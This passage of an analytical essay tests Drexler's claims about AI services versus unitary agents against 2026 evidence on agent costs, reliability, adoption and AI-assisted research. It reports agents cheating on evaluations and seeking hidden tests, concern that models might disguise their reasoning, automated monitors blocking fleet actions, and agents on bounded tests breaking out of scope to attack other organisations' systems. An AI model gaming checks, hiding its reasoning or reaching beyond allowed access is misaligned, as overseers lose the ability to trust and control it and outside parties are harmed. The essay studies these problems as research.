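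Evidence from outside the companies is rarer. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

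According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

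Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This could be consistent with METR's estimate. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, and METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found little or no gain from AI tools that could do hour-long tasks in tests.

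McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, which is roughly the process Drexler described. This gives the barrier claim limited support, because whatever makes better models easier to develop should also help someone build a unitary agent. But it doesn't show that the remaining parts, such as durable memory and the ability to arrive at new goals, are getting easier to build.

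### Agency that people can read

The source of a system's agency also affects how well people can inspect it. After GPT-4's release, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy, asked where the agency in a system built from language models could come from. A model might imitate a person or another agent described in its training text. Developers might select for agency by fine-tuning the model until it does well at some task. Or a programmer might write the agency into the scaffold, with a goal in the prompt and code that turns the model's plans into actions.

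He much preferred the scaffold because people can read the goal, the plans and whatever the system's parts pass to each other, a reason Christiano also gave. They can also change the goal by editing it. Fine-tuning for success leaves no such record. The developer learns that the model gets results but not what it is aiming at, and a model can do well in training while pursuing a different goal from the one the developer intended.

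Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested using fine-tuning to make individual answers truthful and helpful, but not to make a system effective at whole tasks in the world. He was also wary of automatically testing many scaffolds on one fixed task, since the search might favour designs whose goals don't appear in the text they pass around. He knew that such restraint might not last, because AI researchers have often found that general methods with more computation overtake designs that people understand. This observation is known as the "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. But he thought that readable agents could use more computation too, and that developers might accept some loss of efficiency to keep them readable.

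Developers have mostly done what he advised against. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks searches for whatever is effective, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* selected scaffolds by their scores on a fixed benchmark. His argument still has some force, because trained agents still write out their reasoning and request their tools in text. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read the model's reasoning for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and found none. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurance, which it couldn't verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

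That assurance matters much more for a trained agent than for the agents of 2023. When all of an agent's direction comes from the prompt, there is little to find beyond the written plan. Training that shapes what a model does may also shape the plan it writes, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a system with its own goals might have reason to misstate its thoughts. A programmer can delete a bad goal from a scaffold in seconds, but a learned habit of looking for the hidden tests isn't in the scaffold's code. Removing it takes further training, with checks that the habit can't fool.

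## What it costs to run an agent reliably

An agent built in an afternoon may still be expensive to run. If it fails half the time, its user pays for the failures as well as the successes, and often pays a person to tell them apart. Because this objection is about running costs, a cheap wrapper or a model that a laboratory has already trained doesn't answer it.

### Errors over many steps

The usual argument is that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of getting through *n* steps is

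P = q^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 99.8% accuracy per step, which means making fewer than a quarter as many mistakes.

Real agents depart from this formula mainly because they can notice a mistake, for instance from a failed test, and repair it. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes,

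P = (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. If it can repair four in five of its mistakes, its chance of success rises to 82%. The repairs take extra steps, but usually far fewer than starting again. Sumner's port of Bun began with about 16,000 compiler errors and ended with every test passing, which would have been practically impossible if a single mistake had made the whole task fail.

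But an agent can only repair a mistake it can detect. The compiler listed Bun's errors, whereas Auto-GPT received no signal that the privacy policy it wrote for Piltch's website was false. The simple formula is more accurate for work like that, although the mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get dozens of later steps wrong as a result.

### Success half the time or four times in five

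METR's main time horizons are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs, so it also estimates horizons at 80%. On the curve that METR fits, the length of task an agent completes with probability *p* is

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of it. A model with a 12-hour horizon, like Claude Opus 4.6, would then manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time and seven-minute tasks 99% of the time. With a *β* of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The seven-minute figure is very rough, because a few faulty tasks could account for a 1% failure rate.

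The 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions. Opus 4.6's failures on very easy tasks flattened the curve, which raised its 50% horizon but would tend to lower its 80% horizon. A user who needs reliability can give the agent shorter tasks, but then someone has to divide up the work and describe each part.

### The cost of a completed task

If a user repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the average number of attempts is one divided by the success rate. So

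expected cost of a completed task = (run cost + checking cost) / success rate.

Suppose a run costs $2 and a person paid $120 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each result, so each check costs $30. The table compares this case with a much cheaper run and with a check that a program does for almost nothing.

| Success rate | $2 run, $30 check | $0.20 run, $30 check | $2 run, free check |
|---|---|---|---|
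| 50% | $64.00 | $60.40 | $4.00 |
| 80% | $40.00 | $37.75 | $2.50 |

When a person checks each run, checking accounts for 94% of the cost. Making the run ten times cheaper saves less than $4 per completed task, while raising the success rate from 50% to 80% saves $24. A user would therefore save money with the more reliable agent at any price below $21.20 per run. If checking is free, the agent with a 50% success rate costs only $4 per completed task.

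The formula assumes that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is wrong if the agent lacks some necessary ability. Suppose instead that the user tries once and, if the agent fails, pays a person $120 to do the job. The average cost is then $92 at a 50% success rate and $56 at 80%. So an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if checking its work takes much less time than doing the job.

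*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a case in which spending more on a run made the agent much more reliable. When the agent had only the original bug report for one repair task, it succeeded 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. With ten more structured descriptions of the same bug, the overall rate was 99.6%, so better instructions could improve reliability about as much as more thinking. On most of the study's five tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded anyway, so more thinking could only have added to the cost.

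In the same study, stored text that the scaffold sent again made up 90% of the tokens in a low-effort run but only 27% of the cost. The model's output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Resending a long history therefore adds less to the cost than token counts suggest, provided that the storage works.

Running costs rise steeply as an agent nears the limit of its ability. The philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest, but $13 an hour at the point where more spending barely lengthened the tasks it could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. It failed half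 of the tasks of that length, so an hour of completed work would cost about $700, not counting the cost of checking it.

Ord thinks the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR only estimated them. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The pattern is more convincing than the dollar figures, since Ord found it within individual models as well as between them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to some of his related arguments but agrees that harder tasks often need more steps.

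### When the check is wrong

All of these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a run succeeded. In its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different 50% horizons depending on how it scored the model's cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
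| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which makes the interval so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. That figure is also the most useful for a buyer, who wants the work done and not just a passing score.

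A buyer who checks results only with tests will accept some of the cheats. Suppose an agent does the job properly in 80% of runs and passes a free check by cheating in another 5%. About one in 17 accepted results is bad. If each bad result costs $500 to find and repair later, the average cost rises from the $2.50 in the table to about $32, not far below the $40 with a human check. Human checks also take longer if the reviewer has to find out how the agent reached its result.

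### How much human attention agents need

In September 2026 OpenAI reported on agents used by its own research staff. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier identified the interventions, and a brief hint counted the same as a long rescue. If a person stepped in twice during a six-hour task, for ten minutes each time, that would be about 6% of the time the task would take a person. The finding is good evidence that people still need to supervise these agents on long tasks, but weak evidence that the agents cost more than they save.

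By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so its researchers can't have watched most of the work as it happened. In November Epoch AI reported that it had tried six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. That standard is demanding, and a model that fails it can still be useful with supervision.

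He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened when a software company used AI to produce much more code. They analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting) they merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

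| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 to 44 |
| All pull requests | Up 3.1 times |
| Number of reviewers | Up 1.5 times |
| Share with any human review | 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% to 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% to 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with, and the company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which slightly favours the view that the missing human reviews would have caught little and that part of the checking was avoidable. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. If human reviewers would have caught such problems, the company has only postponed the work of dealing with them.

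Running costs also stopped being negligible as spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, spending per pull request was roughly $19, more than ten times as much as at the start but still less than the $30 that a 15-minute review would cost at $120 an hour. Other firms may get less for their money, because this company encouraged the tools and had many new projects to use them on.

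Studies disagree on whether agents' code takes longer to review. He and colleagues found that, for changes of similar size by the same developer, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied were accepted faster on average than human ones. The paper suggests that the agents may have had narrower tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents also attracted more comments.

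Fast acceptance may also mean that nobody looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers at 224 organisations reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few people who submit many pull requests may account for it.

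### Falling prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025, among models that offered the best value at the time. It calculated cost by multiplying the tokens a model used on the benchmark by the cheapest available price for those tokens. The estimate for software repair is much less certain than those for science and mathematics because it rests on only 19 models.

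Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This happened even though last year's ability gets much cheaper, because newer, more expensive models keep replacing the leading ones. About half of the measured progress on a test of advanced science questions was associated with higher spending, but progress on software repair depended much less on it.

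A newer estimate gives even more reason to expect cheap agents. In September 2026 David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 13 per year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and assumed that the buyer always switched to the cheapest model that could reach the score. The cost fell by an average of 66% per quarter when a score was first reached, but by only 32% two years later. They caution that developers may train models for the tests and that real users don't switch so readily. The tests are also mostly self-contained problems, which are a weak guide to the cost of long tasks with tools.

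*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu compared models' listed prices with their ability, as estimated from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that could do more for a similar price, while price cuts to existing models averaged only about 7% a year. The fall stopped in the first seven months of 2026.

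A lower price per token may not mean a lower price per task, because a newer model may use more tokens. Zhu's first version reported that the price per completed task had fallen too, but he withdrew that result. In the revised paper, one estimate shows a fall and two show a rise, and the intervals all include no change. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to earlier months. His data also cover just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

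Cheaper tokens may not make long tasks much cheaper to complete. Suppose that each attempt costs *a* per hour of human work, a person costs *w* per hour, and the success rate halves with every additional *h* hours of task length. Leaving checking aside, repeated attempts by the agent cost less than a person only if

t < h × log₂(w/a).

With *w* at $120 and *a* at $12, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to about 3.3 times its 50% horizon. If *a* falls to $1.20, the limit rises to about 6.6 times the horizon, so a tenfold price cut helps only as much as doubling the horizon would. The price cut helps even less if a human check is added. Buyers therefore have good reason to choose an expensive model if it succeeds more often, and general price declines may not lower their spending much.

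### Services have the same checking costs

These results narrow the expectation that agents are costly. A bounded agent can be expensive to run on tasks near the limit of its ability and on tasks where a person has to judge the result, but very cheap on shorter tasks that a program can check reliably.

Most of the checking cost would be the same for a service that isn't an agent. If a model writes a software fix in a single call, someone still has to check whether it works. People check human work too, as the 89% review rate at He and colleagues' company shows. So the cost of checking doesn't show that agents cost more than services. It also doesn't bear directly on Drexler's difficulty claim, which is about development costs.

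Services can cost less than an agent if people check their work at more points. Take a task of 100 steps with a 1% chance of an unrepaired mistake at each. If an agent's run costs $2 and a person checks the result at the end for $30, a completed task costs about $87 on average, counting failed attempts. If ten services do ten steps each, and a person checks every part before the next begins, a mistake wastes only one part of the work. The average total is then about $35 if each check costs $3, but about $113 if each costs $10. Dividing work among services therefore saves money only when the intermediate results are cheap to check. An agent's user can add the same checks, but this makes the agent more like a workflow.

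Drexler argues that a fleet needs human advice on each new situation only once. This applies less well to code review, because each pull request is different. Developers can add a test for a recurring mistake, as Sumner did when he changed his reviewers' instructions, but some checking still has to start afresh with each pull request.

A unitary agent would be harder to supervise. The cost formula doesn't apply to an open-ended goal, because there is no completed task to check and no point at which spending must stop. Someone would have to keep monitoring the agent or accept the risk of leaving it alone. If it also modified itself, earlier checks would be less useful for predicting its later behavior. This supports Drexler's view that customers would often prefer bounded systems, though nobody can measure the extra cost without a working unitary agent.

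## How common agents are, and of which kind

Businesses now use agents widely. This doesn't by itself contradict Drexler, who expected bounded agents to be common. He doubted only that there would be much practical reason to build unitary ones, and he expected strong services to exist first. Testing those two claims requires knowing which kind of agent people are running, and most surveys don't collect that information.

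### What companies report

In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey had 595 respondents from large organisations, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The rise is too large to be sampling error alone, though people who answer such surveys may be keener on AI than those who don't.

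An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department. When McKinsey asked about each business function separately, at most about 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

The use of agents has grown, but the share of respondents who attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI was 37%, the same as in 2025. The question covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, which are more widespread than agents, so the answers don't show whether agents pay for themselves. Coding agents do seem to affect budgets. About 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

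Other surveys give very different figures. The news site PYMNTS published a study of large American companies in November. Inc. Russia reports on a Deloitte survey of 501 business leaders, and Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports on a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes VentureBeat's survey of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents.

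| Reported by | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Their company uses agentic AI | 89% |
| Plumb | They let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year | 56% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Their large organisation is scaling agents | 40% |
| PYMNTS | They would let agents complete tasks, with approval or independently | 20% |
| Inc. Russia | They use several agents in a coordinated way and at scale | About 15% |
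| Sostav | They let agents decide without human approval in several business functions | 10% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from differences in what the surveys ask. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) calls definitions of AI agents "nebulous", and a manager who fills in a survey is unlikely to check whether a product chooses its own next step or follows a fixed path. The figures are lower when the question is about agents acting without approval, so a company can truthfully report using agents that it allows to do little more than look things up. None of the questions is about agents that set their own goals or modify themselves, so even the 89% figure does not measure how common unitary agents are.

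### Where the agents work

Programming is the largest use of agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an analysis by Anthropic in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the company's public API. The headline overstates this result, because more than half of the calls came from other kinds of work, though each of those fields may account for only a small share.

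Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects in which coding agents are active has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, enough to make the agent part of their ordinary working day. These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells the product, though others can check the activity on GitHub.

Revenue from coding agents is harder to determine. Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share sale in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and most of it came from customers who pay by use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's rise to its early focus on training models to write code. Neither article gives a separate figure for agents.

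PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), which is investment research, not an audited account, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. That would be $625 million a quarter, or about 13% of Anthropic's $4.7 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Coding agents probably account for a larger share, because other companies also sell agents that run on Claude and pay Anthropic for the tokens.

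Spending per person suggests the same. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April. That company had no spending limit, so a typical developer may cost much less, but the gap is more than elevenfold.

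Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* discusses whether demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Revenue rose by about 147% from the first quarter to the second, but only by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. One slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. If he is right, some customers moved to another company's agents.

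Chipmakers and data-centre operators are preparing for more agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate measures what the hardware could run, not how many agents people ran on it.

The largest single group of agents with a published count is at Anthropic, an AI laboratory. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. These are simultaneous runs, which may all use a handful of models and one or two scaffolds. Counting runs therefore gives a far larger number of agents in the world than counting designs.

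### Four kinds of agent

A unitary agent would combine an open-ended goal, persistence, self-modification, broad competence and little human direction. The table compares typical examples of four kinds of current agent on these features.

| Feature | Coding session | Computer-use assistant | Standing personal agent | Laboratory's research fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal | No, usually one change to a program | No, usually one errand | Sometimes, such as keeping a mailbox in order | Each run has a task, but the laboratory's aim of building better models is open-ended |
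| Persistence | Ends with the session, though its files remain | Ends with the errand | Runs or restarts indefinitely and keeps notes | Each run ends and others follow |
| Self-modification | Can edit its instructions but not its model | None | Can edit its notes and perhaps its scaffold, but not its model | Helps to build the next model |
| Breadth | A general model, used for code | Most tasks on a screen, with errors | Messages, files and accounts | AI research and engineering |
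| Human direction | Frequent | The user sets the errand | Mostly when the user sets it up | People assign and supervise the work, and programs monitor it |

Coding sessions and computer-use assistants are services in Drexler's sense because each delivers a result for a set task and then stops. A programmer who spends 20 hours a week with a coding agent is also present to redirect it.

Standing personal agents such as OpenClaw are closer to the border, since they persist and may have a goal with no natural end. They are also less common than their fame suggests. Inc. Russia quotes Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, as saying that technically skilled people took up OpenClaw quickly but most others found it too complicated. Cisco sells to businesses that are adopting agents, so Patel has no obvious reason to play down demand. Even a personal agent that runs for a year gets its goal from its owner,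 and its model stays the same unless the provider replaces it.

A research fleet is harder to classify. Anthropic rates its research work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that AL4 work rose from less than 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. At AL5 the AI would also identify the problem and decide what work the problem required. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level.

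AL5 matters most here because a system that finds its own problems no longer depends on a person for its goals. The step from AL3, where a person directs the work closely, to AL4 changes how much of a task the agent does, but staff still choose the task. Anthropic made the ratings itself from records such as Slack messages, and they may be generous or harsh, but the company had little reason to hide AL5 work in a post about how fast AI was advancing.

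People guide the fleet's work at Anthropic, but programs do most of the monitoring. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of those. Drexler allowed for something like this in section 24, where he distinguishes between taking part in AI research, guiding it and monitoring it, and argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the central research loop.

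No single run changes the model it uses, but the runs together help produce the model that later runs will use. The fleet therefore modifies itself only in the sense that it improves as a whole over time. Drexler expected this sort of improvement and contrasted it with improvement inside a single agent. The contrast was sharper in 2019, when one could picture a network and its designer as two unrelated programs, than it is now that one version of Claude works on the next.

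### Parts and wholes

The world of 2026 arguably resembles the one Drexler described. Companies sell agents by the amount of work they do, like a service. Large jobs such as the port of Bun use separate agents to translate, critique and fix code. Anthropic's fleet has a separate monitor that can stop an agent's action. The agents work on tasks people set, mostly in one field, and a new product for another field usually needs new tools and instructions rather than a new model.

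The main difficulty for this reading is that the parts are so alike. Drexler argued in section 17 that the best way to build broad abilities was to combine well-focused competencies, but developers have trained general models and given them many roles. In the port of Bun, the critics were copies of the same model as the translator, so they may have shared blind spots that separately built systems wouldn't share. A buyer who wants competing proposals from independent systems has only a few models to choose from.

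Longer sessions make bounded agents look more like standing ones, but length alone doesn't make a goal open-ended, because a session that runs all night and stops in the morning still has an end point. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs, although Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that METR found the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's study of millions of interactions is better evidence. The Decoder reports that the study found agents working more independently than before.

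More seriously, some of the features in the table are settings. The owner of a coding agent can add a timer and stop requiring approval for its actions within minutes, which turns a session into something like a standing agent. Human review can also be a setting in a business, where an engineer can configure a system to release new code as soon as automatic tests pass, so the number of bounded agents in use is a poor guide to how many will still be bounded next year.

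But settings control only persistence and human direction. Breadth comes from training, and a system that changed its own model would need access to the model's weights, a training process and a way to tell whether the result was better. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI have all three, while their ordinary customers have none, whatever the settings. It is therefore much easier to turn a service into a unitary agent inside the companies that train models than it is for their customers.

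Since Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between services and agents, one could call a standing assistant a service because its owner chose the goal, and a research fleet a set of services because each run stops. It is more informative to compare present agents with his expectations feature by feature. They still match what he expected on goals and self-modification. They differ on breadth, because the broad system came first and people narrowed it to particular jobs. Whether they differ on persistence now depends largely on what the user wants.

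### A bounded task is not yet a bounded agent

In 2026, several agents given bounded tests acted outside the tests' scope and interfered with other organisations' systems. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions OpenAI models that hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Epoch AI reported attempts on its website during another company's evaluation in October.

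A task is bounded if its description specifies what to do and when to stop, but an agent working on it is bounded only if something also limits what it can use and reach. In the short program at the start of this account, the step limit caps the number of passes but doesn't restrict what `execute` can do in each one. If the program runs on a computer with an open internet connection, a single pass can affect a stranger's server.

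So it isn't safe to classify an agent by its instructions alone, as the surveys roughly do. Drexler also put weight on enforced limits. He argues in section 9 that restricting a system's resources and information at its boundaries constrains what it can do, and he writes in section 14 that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study. The incidents are a reason to take the need for that study more seriously than most readers did in 2019.

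They don't show that the agents were unitary. An agent can overstep its limits to complete the task it was given, just as an employee can break the law to meet a sales target. That is dangerous, but a different problem from a system that forms its own lasting goals.

Small rates of misbehaviour also add up in a large fleet. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, out of more than a billion. For *n* decisions and a blocking rate *p*, the expected number of blocked actions is

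np = 1,000,000,000 / 47,000 ≈ 21,000,

or almost 700 a day. Many of these may have been harmless actions that the monitor misjudged, and the count leaves out any harmful ones that it missed. But a company that runs agents on this scale can't rely on each agent's good behaviour to keep the work within bounds. It has to pay for monitoring, which adds to the running cost.

### What buyers and laboratories want

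The incentive claim would be weaker if customers regularly chose unitary agents for work that bounded ones could do. The adoption figures give no evidence that they do, or even that anyone offers them the choice. Companies mostly use agents cautiously and buy them as services. In the PYMNTS study, 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Deloitte found that use was growing mainly in repetitive, low-risk work with a quick return, such as customer support. According to Inc. Russia, each manager at Cisco has a token budget and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

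The companies may be cautious because they think greater autonomy would add little value, as Drexler did, or because they think it would add a lot but can't yet trust the agents. Only the first explanation supports Drexler, and two survey results suggest the second. The leaders in the Tata survey said that security, risk management and corporate rules mattered more to them than cost or speed when they chose AI systems. Plumb reports that the share of organisations that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, the sharpest change in any of these surveys.

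That figure combines current practice with plans, so it may have fallen because organisations postponed something they had not yet started. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the fall. But if the change is real, it is some evidence against Branwen's view that buyers will hand over more control as AI improves, since agents are unlikely to have become less capable between July and August. Buyers seem to need evidence that an agent is reliable, and Plumb suggests that their methods of judging reliability still have gaps. If those methods improve, demand for autonomy may return quickly.

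OpenClaw is the best evidence of demand for more than help with bounded tasks. Its users were enthusiasts, and early enthusiasm for Auto-GPT faded when its agents didn't work, but OpenClaw was good enough to start a product category. It shows that some people see practical value in a persistent agent, though not that they want one that chooses its own purposes.

The laboratories have stronger reasons to go further. By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus has to appeal to investors, and thezvi is summarising it in his own terms. Even so, Anthropic, whose models bring in billions of dollars a quarter, evidently sees a large commercial reward in AI that improves AI.

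Whether this refutes the incentive claim depends on how Anthropic automates its research. The fleet Anthropic has described is much closer to Drexler's network of task-bound systems than to a single agent that rewrites itself. The incentive to automate research is not evidence against Drexler as long as people keep choosing what the research is for.

Competition could push AI companies to stop leaving strategic research decisions to people. Drexler's argument that such decisions leave people time to think is plausible when a research project takes months. If agents could finish one in an afternoon, the people choosing the next project would hold up the work, and a laboratory that kept them in that role might fall behind one that didn't. Anthropic's ratings suggest that this had not happened there by August. The incentive claim therefore holds up well for AI companies' customers but is much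 less secure for the companies themselves.

### Which came first

Agents appeared before comprehensive services. Such services did not exist on 30 March 2023, when Auto-GPT appeared, and they do not exist now, when nearly half of the recorded work of agents on Anthropic's API is in one profession. The order claim would therefore be false if it were about bounded agents.

Whether Drexler is right about unitary agents is still an open question. He writes in his abstract that strongly self-modifying agents will probably emerge in a world that already has "general superintelligent-level capabilities". Neither those agents nor that world has arrived. The absence of unitary agents so far is consistent with his claim, but equally consistent with the view that both will arrive in the same year.

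At a lower level of ability, the gap between service and agent depends on whether we count the first agents or the first dependable ones. Richards published a program that ran GPT-4 as an agent only 16 days after the model became available as a service, which favours Wei Dai's suspicion that joining the parts would add little delay. But the first agents couldn't reliably do over many steps what the model could do in one. GPT-4 reportedly wrote BabyAGI's code in 2023, but by Willison's account coding agents didn't become dependable for everyday work until November 2025, more than two and a half years later.

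The longer interval is more relevant because the order claim concerns capable agents, not demonstrations. But it may not be a good guide to the future, since laboratories spent much of that time learning how to train models to act and won't have to learn it again. Developers now usually train new, more capable models to work in a loop before releasing them, so the service and the bounded agent go on sale together.

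Drexler describes agents as a class of products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". Bounded agents may not be necessary to progress, but they now help drive it. They write software that companies would otherwise have bought, and they lead a quarter of the research at a company that builds AI. If services do become comprehensive, agents will have done much of the development.

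This matters for the order claim because Drexler hoped people would have time to use strong services for advice and security before strong unitary agents appeared. A fleet of agents that can develop any service could probably also develop the missing parts of a unitary agent, as his own barrier claim implies. Strong services might still come first, but a laboratory could make the interval as short as it chose.
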